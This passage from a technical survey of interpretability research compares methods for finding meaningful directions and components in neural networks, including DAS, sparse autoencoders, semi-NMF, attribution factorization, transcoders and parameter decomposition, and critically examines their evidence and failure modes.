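Makelov and colleagues searched for this signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. They trained one direction in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream just after it. The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, when they patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. A fall of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

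| What they patched | Fall in preference | Answers reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer, yet copying one direction within it removed nearly half of the model's preference. Most of that effect disappeared without the part that the MLP's output ignores. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so there they removed the part that three of the name-copying heads ignore.)

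Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is a strong null baseline, because the random MLP cannot have learned anything about names. They expect the illusion in any MLP between two parts of a network that communicate through the residual stream.

The same mechanism may explain why a small change to an MLP's weights can make a model state a new fact even in layers that do not seem to store the old one, as Hase and colleagues (2023) found. Makelov and colleagues showed that in many layers of GPT-2 XL such an edit is nearly equivalent to changing one direction in the MLP's activations, and that the effect depended almost entirely on the disconnected part of that direction. An edit can therefore work through a dormant direction, so its success doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

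### A reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, c is the value that carries the input, but its direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which cancels out in 2b + c. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The direction has lost 80% of its effect, so the test would count it as illusory.

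The same calculation for (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives 2.6, a loss of only 60%, so the test ranks the illusory direction above the faithful one. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remaining part to length one, which they expect to make the problem worse. In this network, only one direction, (0, 2, 1), affects the output, so rescaling restores the full effect in both cases and the test can't distinguish the faithful direction from the illusory one.

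Wu and colleagues conclude more broadly that "illusion" is the wrong word, because activations normally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can easily have a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that rotating the tiny network's hidden layer can swap the roles of the faithful and illusory directions. But they argued that in a real transformer the rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, which is a much less natural description of the network.

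The two groups also disagree about how large the MLP effect is. The patch reversed only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues call a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a percentage fall in preference can mislead, since a change in probability from 50.5% to 50.25% roughly halves the preference without changing any answers. But the model's preference was much stronger than in that example. It favored the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a 46.7% fall in log-odds reduces that to about 6.5 to 1. This is a substantial effect for one direction in one layer, even if it seldom reverses the answer.

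The reply's criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so that direction may only produce one particular answer. Their directions for names, however, worked on new names and sentence templates.

The reply shows that a direction is not necessarily misleading just because patching it fails once the disconnected part is removed. But the evidence against the MLP direction in GPT-2 also includes the failed whole-layer patch and the success with random weights, and the tiny network is not a counterexample to either. The two groups also agree on where the signal is. In their own training runs, Wu and colleagues reversed 70% of answers by patching the residual stream after layer 8, but only 4% by patching the MLP.

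### Comparisons on known variables

The sentences about Mary and John also allow a direct test of SAEs, because researchers know which properties of the prompt the model needs. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) builds a supervised dictionary from three of these properties: the repeated name, the other name, and their order. The component for each value, such as "the repeated name is John", is the average activation over prompts with that value minus the overall average. An activation is then approximately the overall average plus one component for each property, and a researcher can change a name by subtracting its component and adding the one for a different name.

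These edits matched the effect of patching the whole activation more than 80% of the time. The supervised dictionary therefore shows that a simple and effective linear description exists, at least for this task, and an unsupervised method could in principle find it.

To compare SAEs without assuming that their components match the three properties, Makelov and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which components to remove and add for each prompt, with the goal of bringing the activation as close as possible to the one from the changed prompt. With SAEs trained on these sentences, editing two to six components could change the order of the names, but edits had only limited success in changing the names themselves. With SAEs trained on ordinary web text, the edits often required 32 or more components and often removed nearly the whole reconstruction. Such an edit nearly replaces the activation,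 which would work with any dictionary. The web-text SAEs did no better than SAEs trained on the task with frozen random components. Makelov and colleagues had not tuned the SAEs exhaustively, so better training might narrow the gap.

SAEs can miss a variable that the network uses because its components are slightly shorter than another variable's, which was a worry raised by the experiments on easy and hard features. One attention head in GPT-2 uses both names, and removing either changes the head's effect on the answer by a similar amount. The components for the non-repeated name are slightly longer, and SAEs reliably found many of them but few for the repeated name. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the longer components in the activations, the SAEs found more of the components for the repeated name.

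*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), extended such comparisons to more tasks and models. It starts with a hypothesis about an intermediate variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question or the carry in an addition problem. The sum 17 + 25 carries a one and 30 + 47 does not, so patching the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of patches that give the predicted output.

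The benchmark compares DAS with three ready-made sets of directions: the raw coordinates of the residual stream, principal components, and the components of public SAEs. For each ready-made set, training selects which directions to patch. The scores are averages over layers, and those for the answer's position come from school science questions.

| Directions | Position, Gemma 2 2B | Position, Llama 3.1 8B | Carried one, Gemma 2 2B | Carried one, Llama 3.1 8B |
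| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 76 | 74 | 31 | 54 |
| Raw coordinates | 63 | 69 | 33 | 47 |
| PCA | 64 | 72 | 32 | 37 |
| SAE | 54 | 55 | 32 | 38 |

SAE components scored lower than raw coordinates in all four columns, though by only one point for the carried one in Gemma. Training an SAE therefore did not make these variables easier to isolate. PCA roughly matched raw coordinates on the multiple-choice questions. These scores don't show that single coordinates or principal components are meaningful, because a selection can include many directions.

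DAS has an advantage because it trains its directions to improve the score itself. Its results still indicate what is possible, and Mueller and colleagues applied it to the residual stream, where the subspace illusion is less likely. Every method fails to nearly the same extent on Gemma's carried one, so the problem there may be that the model does not add numbers in the hypothesised way.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants substantially improved scores on the same benchmark later in 2025 with nonlinear methods. Some variables may not lie along straight directions. But a trained nonlinear map can also compute things from an activation that the network does not compute, which is why Bricken and colleagues kept their encoder simple.

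### Steering and detection in practice

A component can be useful in practice without being faithful to the network's computation. A developer who wants to detect a topic in a model's activations, or make the model write about it, can use any direction that works. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from existing labels for SAE components, which should have favoured the SAEs.

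For steering, they added a direction while the model responded to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent response about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the instruction scores zero. They chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

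For detection, the score is the probability that a text containing the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE component chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE component chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
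| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes the model with small changes to its weights. ReFT-r1 trains one direction to both detect a concept and steer the model. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering. SAEs also did poorly as detectors unless the component was chosen using labelled examples, and even then they barely beat a word-counting classifier, which scored 0.914. They remained weak when only about 1% of texts contained the concept, which is closer to the conditions in which a monitor would be used.

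PCA scored low partly because of how Wu and colleagues used it. They took the activations from texts with the concept, subtracted the average activation, and computed the first principal component. That component describes how those texts differ from one another rather than the concept they share.

The linear probe was almost the best detector and one of the worst at steering. Choosing SAE components by how well they detected the concept made detection much better and steering slightly worse. A direction can thus be an excellent sign that a concept is present without being an effective way to produce it. A probe can use any effect of the concept on the activations, including effects that later layers do not use.

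Wu and colleagues also mention a positive practical result for SAEs. In a 2024 study, Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions in code, with the best available trade-off between control and general performance. Wu and colleagues also warn that the automatic labels in AxBench are often shallow, so some of the failures may come from choosing the wrong component.

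Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, support that explanation. When they used a supervised procedure to select and label components, SAE steering came close to LoRA's score on AxBench, so the dictionaries evidently contained much better steering directions than the original labels had identified. They also found that successful steering may not require very sparse SAEs. But supervised selection makes the result less informative about the unsupervised method, because a large dictionary offers thousands of directions to choose from. A fair null baseline would apply the same selection to a dictionary with random components.

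### Semi-NMF on groups of neurons

Semi-NMF offers a different approach to steering that starts with the neurons inside an MLP. Shafran and colleagues use it to find components, which are weighted groups of neurons that tend to be active together. The MLP's second matrix determines what each component adds to the residual stream, so components are more closely connected to the network's mechanisms than directions learned from the residual stream are. Shafran and colleagues labeled each component using the tokens that activate it, which are given by the coefficient matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one component was active on forms of "resonate" and another on phrases about establishing or implementing something.

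The first test checked whether components responded to new text that matched their labels. For each label, GPT-4o-mini wrote five sentences that expressed it and five neutral ones. With 100 components, more than 75% responded more strongly to the matching sentences than to the neutral ones. This result was comparable to that of public SAEs and better than that of SAEs trained on the same data with the same number of components.

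For steering, they gave the models the opening "I think that" and amplified one component. The same amount of steering can affect models very differently, so they set the strength by how much it changed the next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence. They tried seven strengths for both the component and its negative, and generated eight continuations for each of these 14 settings, or 112 per component. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for the concept and for fluency, and they kept each component's best result across the settings.

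Semi-NMF with 100 components beat the SAEs in every layer tested in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, which had the advantage of 72 sentences with each concept and 72 without. Shafran and colleagues suggest that difference-in-means averages in unrelated content from the example sentences, especially in early layers.

The comparison with SAEs is encouraging, but several choices limit it. The 100 components from the public SAEs were chosen at random, whereas the 100 semi-NMF components were the whole dictionary and had to cover the main patterns in the data. The SAEs of equal size make a fairer comparison in that respect, though SAEs normally have far more components. Shafran and colleagues left out PCA because earlier work had found it weaker than SAEs at steering, so the results don't show how semi-NMF compares with PCA.

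The labels are also a problem in later layers, where Shafran and colleagues based them, for every method, on the tokens whose scores the component directly raises or lowers. If a component raises the scores of "film" and "actor", its label will be about films, and amplifying it will naturally produce text about films. This test is useful for comparing how cleanly different directions work, but it is weak evidence that the label describes what the component does on ordinary text.

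Using a language model as the judge adds some uncertainty. On 50 examples, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings. This is good agreement, but the judge could still make errors that affect one method more than another.

The most specific evidence comes from components for the days of the week. Shafran and colleagues compared the neurons with the largest weights in each component and found a core group that all seven shared. Each component also had neurons of its own, and the Saturday and Sunday components shared more neurons with each other than with the weekday components. Randomly chosen components overlapped little with any of the seven.

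They then amplified each group separately in GPT-2 Large. Each column of the table is for one amplified group, and the rows show how the scores, or logits, of the seven day names changed.

| Change in the score of | Mon only | Tue only | Wed only | Thu only | Fri only | Sat only | Sun only | Shared core |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Monday" | 2.0 | −3.3 | −2.7 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 5.8 |
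| "Tuesday" | −0.8 | 0.5 | −3.2 | −1.0 | −2.8 | −0.7 | −1.7 | 5.7 |
| "Wednesday" | −1.0 | −2.2 | 2.5 | 0.6 | −2.7 | −0.1 | −1.6 | 5.4 |
| "Thursday" | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.7 | 4.5 | −1.6 | −0.7 | −2.0 | 5.8 |
| "Friday" | −0.8 | −2.4 | −4.3 | −0.1 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 6.0 |
| "Saturday" | −1.1 | −3.2 | −3.2 | −1.7 | −1.9 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 5.4 |
| "Sunday" | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −0.5 | −2.6 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

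Each day's own neurons raised that day's logit most and lowered 40 of the 42 logits for other days. This pattern is much more specific than a prediction that the text will mention weekdays, and it would be hard to get by chance. The last column, where all seven days rise by about 5.5, is harder to interpret alone because adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The rise makes the days more likely only if it exceeds the rise for other words.

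Shafran and colleagues conclude that the model builds specific concepts by adding specialised neurons to a shared core. They also reapplied semi-NMF to its own components, using fewer each time, and obtained a tree in which individual days merged into parts of the week and then into a general "day" component. The tree is weaker evidence, because reducing the number of components forces merging whatever the network does. The amplification experiment shows that the neuron groups can have the proposed effects. Ablating the core in sentences that call for a weekday would test whether the model relies on it.

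The experiments used fewer than 500 components, and Shafran and colleagues leave open whether the method works with thousands. A language model probably has many more features, so this few components can only describe broad patterns or a narrow set of texts, such as the sentences about time used to build the tree.

Their next paper, *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), replaced single directions with as many as 32,000 regions of activation space, each with a centre μ and ten directions of local variation. The method beat selected raw coordinates on five of eight MIB tasks. Moving activations towards a region's centre usually steered better than SAE components did, typically scoring about twice as high. The steered activation is (1 − α)x + αμ, where x is the original activation, so at α = 1 it is the centre of a cluster of real activations. This should be less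 likely to produce an unnatural activation than adding an arbitrary amount of one direction. But a strong shift also erases everything else in x, so we learn little from its success about which part of the new activation produced the effect.

### Evidence of normal use

Steering can succeed even when the components are partly arbitrary. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, dictionaries that stayed close to random starting directions matched trained ones on editing. How later layers respond to a direction depends on those layers, and a direction can affect them even if it only partly overlaps with the directions they use.

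To show that the network normally uses a direction, a researcher also has to show that its coefficient varies on real inputs, that earlier layers produce this variation, and that later layers respond to it within its usual range. Makelov and colleagues checked all three for the direction they found in GPT-2's residual stream. Its coefficient clearly separated sentences with one order of names from those with the other. The attention heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the signal wrote to this direction.

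They also calculated, without using DAS, the direction to which the name-copying heads' attention is most sensitive. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Patching along the calculated direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 111.5%, so the result did not depend on training a direction to have that effect.

These checks were possible because Wang and colleagues had already worked out which heads write the signal and which read it. Nobody has that information for most components of a language model.

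## Decomposing attributions, gradients, layer functions and weights

When a decomposition depends only on activations, researchers have to find out afterwards what later layers do with its components. Some methods take this into account from the start by factorizing attributions or gradients instead of activations, training a dictionary to preserve the network's output, approximating the function a layer computes, or splitting up the weights.

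### Attributions in a game-playing network

In the video game CoinRun, the player runs and jumps through a randomly generated level, avoids enemies and buzzsaws, and collects a coin at the end. In 2020, researchers trained a convolutional network to play it. From each game image, the network computes probabilities for its next move and a value, roughly its estimated chance of completing the level. The researchers wanted to know which objects raised or lowered this value.

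They applied integrated gradients to a middle layer with 32 channels, using a layer of zeros as the baseline. This gave every channel at every image position a score for its contribution to the value. A coin should have a positive score and a buzzsaw a negative one, but NMF can't handle negative numbers. The researchers therefore split the attribution matrix A into

A⁺ = max(A, 0) and A⁻ = max(−A, 0)

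and stacked the two into one matrix with twice as many rows. For example, the attribution (0.3, −0.2) becomes the rows (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.2). NMF then finds one set of components W with separate coefficients for the two halves, so

A = A⁺ − A⁻ ≈ (H⁺ − H⁻)W

Each component is still a non-negative group of channels, but it can now count for or against success. However, stacking can split a single pattern. If the attribution is always a multiple of (0.3, −0.2), NMF needs two components to describe it. Placing the two halves side by side as extra columns, an alternative mentioned in the paper, would keep the pattern together.

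Applying NMF to attributions instead of activations changes which channels most influence the factors. Suppose one channel has an activation of 10 on a background pattern, and each unit of activation raises the value by 0.001. Another channel has an activation of 1 on a buzzsaw, and each unit lowers the value by 0.1. NMF on activations would fit the background first, because it accounts for far more of the squared error. The attributions are 0.01 for the background and −0.1 for the buzzsaw, so NMF on attributions would fit the buzzsaw first.

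The CoinRun results fit this reasoning. With only four components, NMF on attributions found buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the player or enemies moving right. NMF on activations with 16 components also found coins and buzzsaws, but most of its other components were for walls, boxes, platform ends and the edges of the screen. However, the components from both methods were nearly one-hot, with almost all of each component's weight on a single channel. NMF was therefore mostly selecting channels, and its success here is weak evidence of how well it would work on networks that spread their features over many channels.

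The researchers then tested the components by editing the network. For a component v, they multiplied the weights of the following layer by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

which prevents that layer from reading anything along v. They tested each network on 10,000 levels and recorded the cause of each failure. The table gives the percentage of levels that failed for each reason.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
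| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw component removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy component removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw component made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged. Removing the second component had a slightly less selective effect, perhaps because enemies can change direction. These results are strong evidence that the network normally uses both components, because the edits remove signals present in real play instead of adding artificial ones.

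The last row shows that the buzzsaw component is only part of the mechanism. The original network failed far more often when it couldn't see buzzsaws at all, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect them. Repeated editing made the network at most about 50% blind to buzzsaws without harming its other abilities.

Attributions can also be confusing to interpret. In one image, the buzzsaw component had a positive score at one position and a negative score right beside it. The researchers suspected that correlations between objects caused this. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. In the second case, the wall's attribution would be negative even though the network does not treat walls as a danger.

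The components also depend on which frames the researcher samples. NMF weighted a few thousand frames equally, so rare events had little influence on the components. In one such event, the network apparently misidentified its own crouching character as a buzzsaw, and the value fell from 94% to 85%. In frames like this, much of the attribution often lay outside the components' span.

A change in the levels can have a similar effect. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, and later experiments showed that the network heads for the end even when the coin is elsewhere. If a researcher factorizes attributions from levels with moved coins and finds no coin component, the network may respond less to coins there, or its later layers may give that response less weight. The coin may also still have some attribution, but too little to appear in a short list of components. Finding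 the components on the original levels and then measuring their attributions on the new ones would help distinguish these possibilities.

Training on more diverse levels also seemed to make components more interpretable. Two researchers rated the components of several networks without being told how many levels each network had trained on. On average, they judged about 20% of components interpretable after training on 100 levels and 84% after training on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, though, and the two researchers disagreed on one network, judging 52.5% and 8.75% of its components interpretable.

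NMF can instead summarise the attributions for a single image. *Less Is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks et al., 2024) starts with a method that produces one attribution map per neuron, or about 8,000 maps per image for the classifier ResNet-34. It keeps the maps with the most attribution and uses NMF to reduce them to ten. Each row of the matrix is a neuron's map and each column is a pixel, so the components are regions of one image rather than directions in activation space. The paper compares these regions with the markings that experts use to tell similar birds apart. A match suggests that the classifier relies on the same markings as the experts, but the comparison does not test how it combines them.

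### Gradients with respect to the weights

Attribution scores depend on one chosen output, such as the value in CoinRun. A language model has thousands of possible outputs, and a component may matter for several of them. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, therefore describe each input by how sensitive the model's whole prediction is to changes in its weights. If gᵧ is the gradient of ln p(y|x) with respect to the weights, the per-example Fisher matrix is

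F(x) = Σᵧ p(y|x) gᵧgᵧᵀ

It predicts the effect of a small change δ in the weights:

KL(original‖changed) ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ

Two inputs have similar matrices if the same changes to the weights would disrupt both predictions. Matena and Raffel approximate the matrix for each input i as

F(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ, with every Hᵢⱼ ≥ 0

Each component wⱼ is now a direction in weight space, and Hᵢⱼ measures how much input i depends on it. The full matrix for their main model, with 360 million parameters, would contain about 10¹⁷ numbers. They avoid computing it by randomly projecting the gradients to roughly 8,000 to 16,000 dimensions, which approximately preserves dot products.

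Decompositions based on gradients can also fail to be unique. Suppose a model with two weights has a Fisher matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) for some input. The components (1, 0) and (0, 1) with coefficients of 2 fit this matrix exactly, but so do (1, 1) and (1, −1) with coefficients of 1. Another input whose matrix is a positive multiple of wwᵀ for a single component w would determine the direction of w, because no non-negative combination that includes components in other directions can reproduce that matrix. Activations that contain only one component have the same role in NMF.

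For each component, Matena and Raffel collected the inputs with the largest coefficients. Human evaluators found a common theme for 78% of components in a topic task and 90% in a trivia task, compared with 3% and 1% for random sets of inputs. One trivia component, for example, corresponded to questions about the year a famous person died.

Some components were related to the correct answer even when the model gave a different one. In a task with 151 kinds of user request, the top 16 inputs for 20.5% of components all shared a correct label but did not all share a prediction, compared with 6.3% for SAE components and none for k-means clusters of gradients. The clusters here used only the gradient for the predicted answer, so this difference supports using the whole distribution.

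Matena and Raffel also changed the weights along each component and compared the effect on its top inputs with the effect on random inputs. The average KL divergence was 12.5 to 45 times as large for the top inputs, depending on the task. Changes based on k-means clusters were less selective, with ratios of 3.8 to 33. The top inputs were not unusually sensitive in general, since their Fisher matrices were slightly smaller than those of random inputs.

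This test is not fully independent of the factorization. If the factorization is exact, wⱼ has length one, and the weights change by εwⱼ, the KL formula predicts a divergence of at least ½ε²Hᵢⱼ for input i, so the output must change strongly for inputs with large coefficients. The experiment does show that this prediction holds with the random projection, an imperfect fit and a weight change of realistic size. But any set of directions that fits the Fisher matrices well would pass the test, including the alternative pair in the example with two weights. Matena and Raffel caution that the experiments do not prove that the model implements particular algorithms.

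### Training SAEs on what matters for the output

An SAE can also learn from the output. The end-to-end SAEs that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024 replace the reconstruction error with the KL divergence between the network's original predictions and its predictions when it runs on the SAE's output:

KL + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₚ)

The network's weights stay fixed. This objective doesn't require the SAE's output to resemble the original activation, so the SAE can discard variation that doesn't affect the predictions.

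The saving was large. In the middle of GPT-2 small, they compared three SAEs that raised the loss by similar amounts.

| Training objective | Active components per token | Components in use | Increase in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

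An ordinary SAE therefore uses much of its capacity on things that hardly affect the predictions. But the SAE trained only on the output greatly changed the activations in later layers, so the network may have reached the same predictions in a different way.

Makelov and colleagues' tiny network shows how this can happen. Its hidden values (a, b, c) are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2b + c. To reproduce the output, an end-to-end SAE with one component of length one needs a coefficient of x along c, but only x/2 along b. The direction (0, 2, 1)/√5 needs the smallest coefficient, about 0.45x, so the sparsity penalty favours it over the faithful solution. For an input of x = 5, the SAE would then replace (5, 0, 5) with (0, 2, 1). The output is still 5, but 4 of it comes from b, which is always zero in the real network.

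The third SAE in the table was meant to prevent such shortcuts by adding the squared error in the activations of all later layers to its objective. Its errors in the last layers were almost the same as those of the ordinary SAE, and it needed only about half as many active components. This is a good compromise, but it only works if the shortcut is visible in a later layer. It isn't visible in the tiny network, where the shortcut and the real computation produce the same number by the next step.

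A milder approach keeps reconstruction as the objective and uses gradients only to choose which components are active. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that changes of the same size to an activation could differ in their effect on the loss by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on direction. They therefore modified the top-k SAE. If zᵢ is the encoder's value for component wᵢ, and g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation, their SAE keeps the k components with the highest

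zᵢ(1 + β|wᵢ · g|)

Suppose k is 1 and β is 100. A component with a value of 5 and a gradient of 0.001 along it scores 5.5, while one with a value of 1 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 11. This SAE therefore keeps the second component, whereas an ordinary top-k SAE would keep the first.

On GPT-2 small, the modified SAE raised the model's loss slightly less than an ordinary top-k SAE with the same number of active components. Its components were also much better for steering. Adding one raised the probability of the tokens it pointed towards by more than five times as much on average, mostly because fewer components had no effect. The loss result needs some caution because the gradient of the loss depends on the token that actually comes next, so the SAE can select components using information that the activation does not contain.

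Researchers can also leave the SAE unchanged and select components by their effect on the output. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) scores each component by gradient times activation, because activation alone doesn't measure how much a component influenced the answer. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored components on how well they capture patterns in the input and how clearly they affect the output. Few components scored highly on both, and removing those with weak effects on the output improved steering by a factor of two to three. This helps explain why SAE components that detect a concept well are often poor at producing it. Selecting components this way makes an SAE more useful for steering but does not correct any of its directions.

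### Transcoders

SAEs describe the activations at one point in the network. To explain a computation, a researcher also has to trace how the components at one point produce those at the next, and the MLP in between combines them nonlinearly. A transcoder replaces the MLP instead. It reads the MLP's input x and learns to predict its output:

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + a sparsity penalty, where T(x) = b + h₁d₁ + … + hₚdₚ

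Each coefficient hⱼ is a ReLU or similar function of eⱼ · x plus an offset. Component j therefore reads from one direction, eⱼ, and writes to another, dⱼ. Ignoring any normalisation between the layers, an active component i in an earlier layer, with coefficient hᵢ, contributes hᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ) to the input of component j. Researchers can add up these contributions to draw a graph of how a model reached its answer.

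However, the graph describes the transcoders, which may compute the same outputs in a different way from the layers they replace. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same result from the same list. In his view, an SAE with interpretable components still gives a valid description of what the activations contain, even when it makes the computation hard to follow. A transcoder is meant to describe the computation itself, so it can be wrong in a more serious way.

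His example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately, using two neurons per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Transcoders trained on random sparse inputs learned this solution. Olah then repeated one input, p, in the training data, with a 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. When p made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra component that detected p as a whole and produced the entire output for it, although the layer itself doesn't treat p differently from other inputs.

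Sparsity makes this attractive because the layer's real method needs three active components for p, one for each 1, while a single component can give exactly the same output. That component computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 3 − 2 = 1 for p, and adds the result to the first three outputs. But the two respond differently to small changes in the input. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the real layer raises only the first output, while the single component raises all three by 0.1.

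Olah uses this difference to propose a remedy. The table of how much each output changes with each input is the layer's Jacobian, J, and he adds a penalty on

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating the whole table would take a lot of compute, but multiplying both Jacobians by a random vector and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. The memorising component disappeared, though the components for the first three inputs were still slightly wrong. Olah presents the result as very preliminary. He also doubts that an exact match is desirable in real models, because when a neuron takes part in several features, the Jacobian reflects features that aren't present.

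Each ordinary transcoder replaces a single layer and must reproduce that layer's output, so together they have to follow the network layer by layer, which limits how far they can depart from it. A cross-layer transcoder weakens this constraint because its components read from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The design is meant for features that several layers build up together, which would otherwise appear as a separate component in each layer.

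*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that this freedom can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps. Its test network has four inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, and computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares the pairs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

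The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly for all 16 inputs without using any second-layer components. Its eight active components all read the original inputs and worked as a lookup table. In its graph, the first layer's results therefore seem to play no part in the final answer, but cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the real network. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, recovered both steps.

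We can build a simpler shortcut by hand. Add up the four neurons

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

with one neuron for each choice of signs. If both pairs differ, exactly one neuron gives 4 − 3 = 1, and otherwise all four give 0. This matches the two-step network on every permitted input. But for the input (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0), the two-step network outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0. Testing unusual inputs can thus expose a false mechanism. It can't confirm a true one, because two different methods, such as two ways of multiplying numbers, may agree on every input.

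The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because an already active component can write to additional layers with little added penalty. A common version multiplies a component's activity by the length of all its writing directions joined into one vector. A component with activity 1 that writes a vector of length one to each of four layers then has a penalty of √4 = 2, while four separate components would have a total penalty of 4. Penalizing each layer separately would remove this advantage, but in one informal trial on Qwen 3 models, doing so had little effect on how unevenly the active components were spread over the layers.

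The same problem seems to occur in language models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active components as later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained jointly for all layers, under otherwise matching conditions, had no such imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the model's top prediction came from the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder, whereas with ordinary transcoders they came about equally from all layers.

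The two methods also gave different accounts of how Gemma recalls the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The cross-layer transcoder suggested pure memorisation, with the words of the licence leading almost directly to the answer. Ordinary transcoders suggested that general components for lists of present-tense verbs also contributed. Suppressing those components changed the prediction to "selling", and the same intervention worked on an invented licence. These results favour the second account, but Gemma's real mechanism is unknown, and the ordinary transcoders may have introduced extra intermediate steps.

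### Splitting the weights

Transcoders can depart from the network because they have their own weights. Parameter decomposition avoids this by dividing the network's weights into parts that add up to the original. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a version that relies on attribution. They write all the weights as one long vector θ and look for components with

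θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

They call this property faithfulness, but it doesn't guarantee that the parts are meaningful, since any vector can be split into a sum in countless ways. To narrow the choice, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on each input, keeps only the most important ones, and trains their sum to reproduce the output. It also penalises components whose weight matrices have high rank, so that each component does something simple.

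The method recovered the known mechanisms of three small networks, with small errors. In one, Elhage and colleagues' model of superposition, it found a separate component for each feature. In another, it found functions whose weights were spread over several layers. Methods that decompose one layer's activations would not easily identify each of these functions as a single mechanism.

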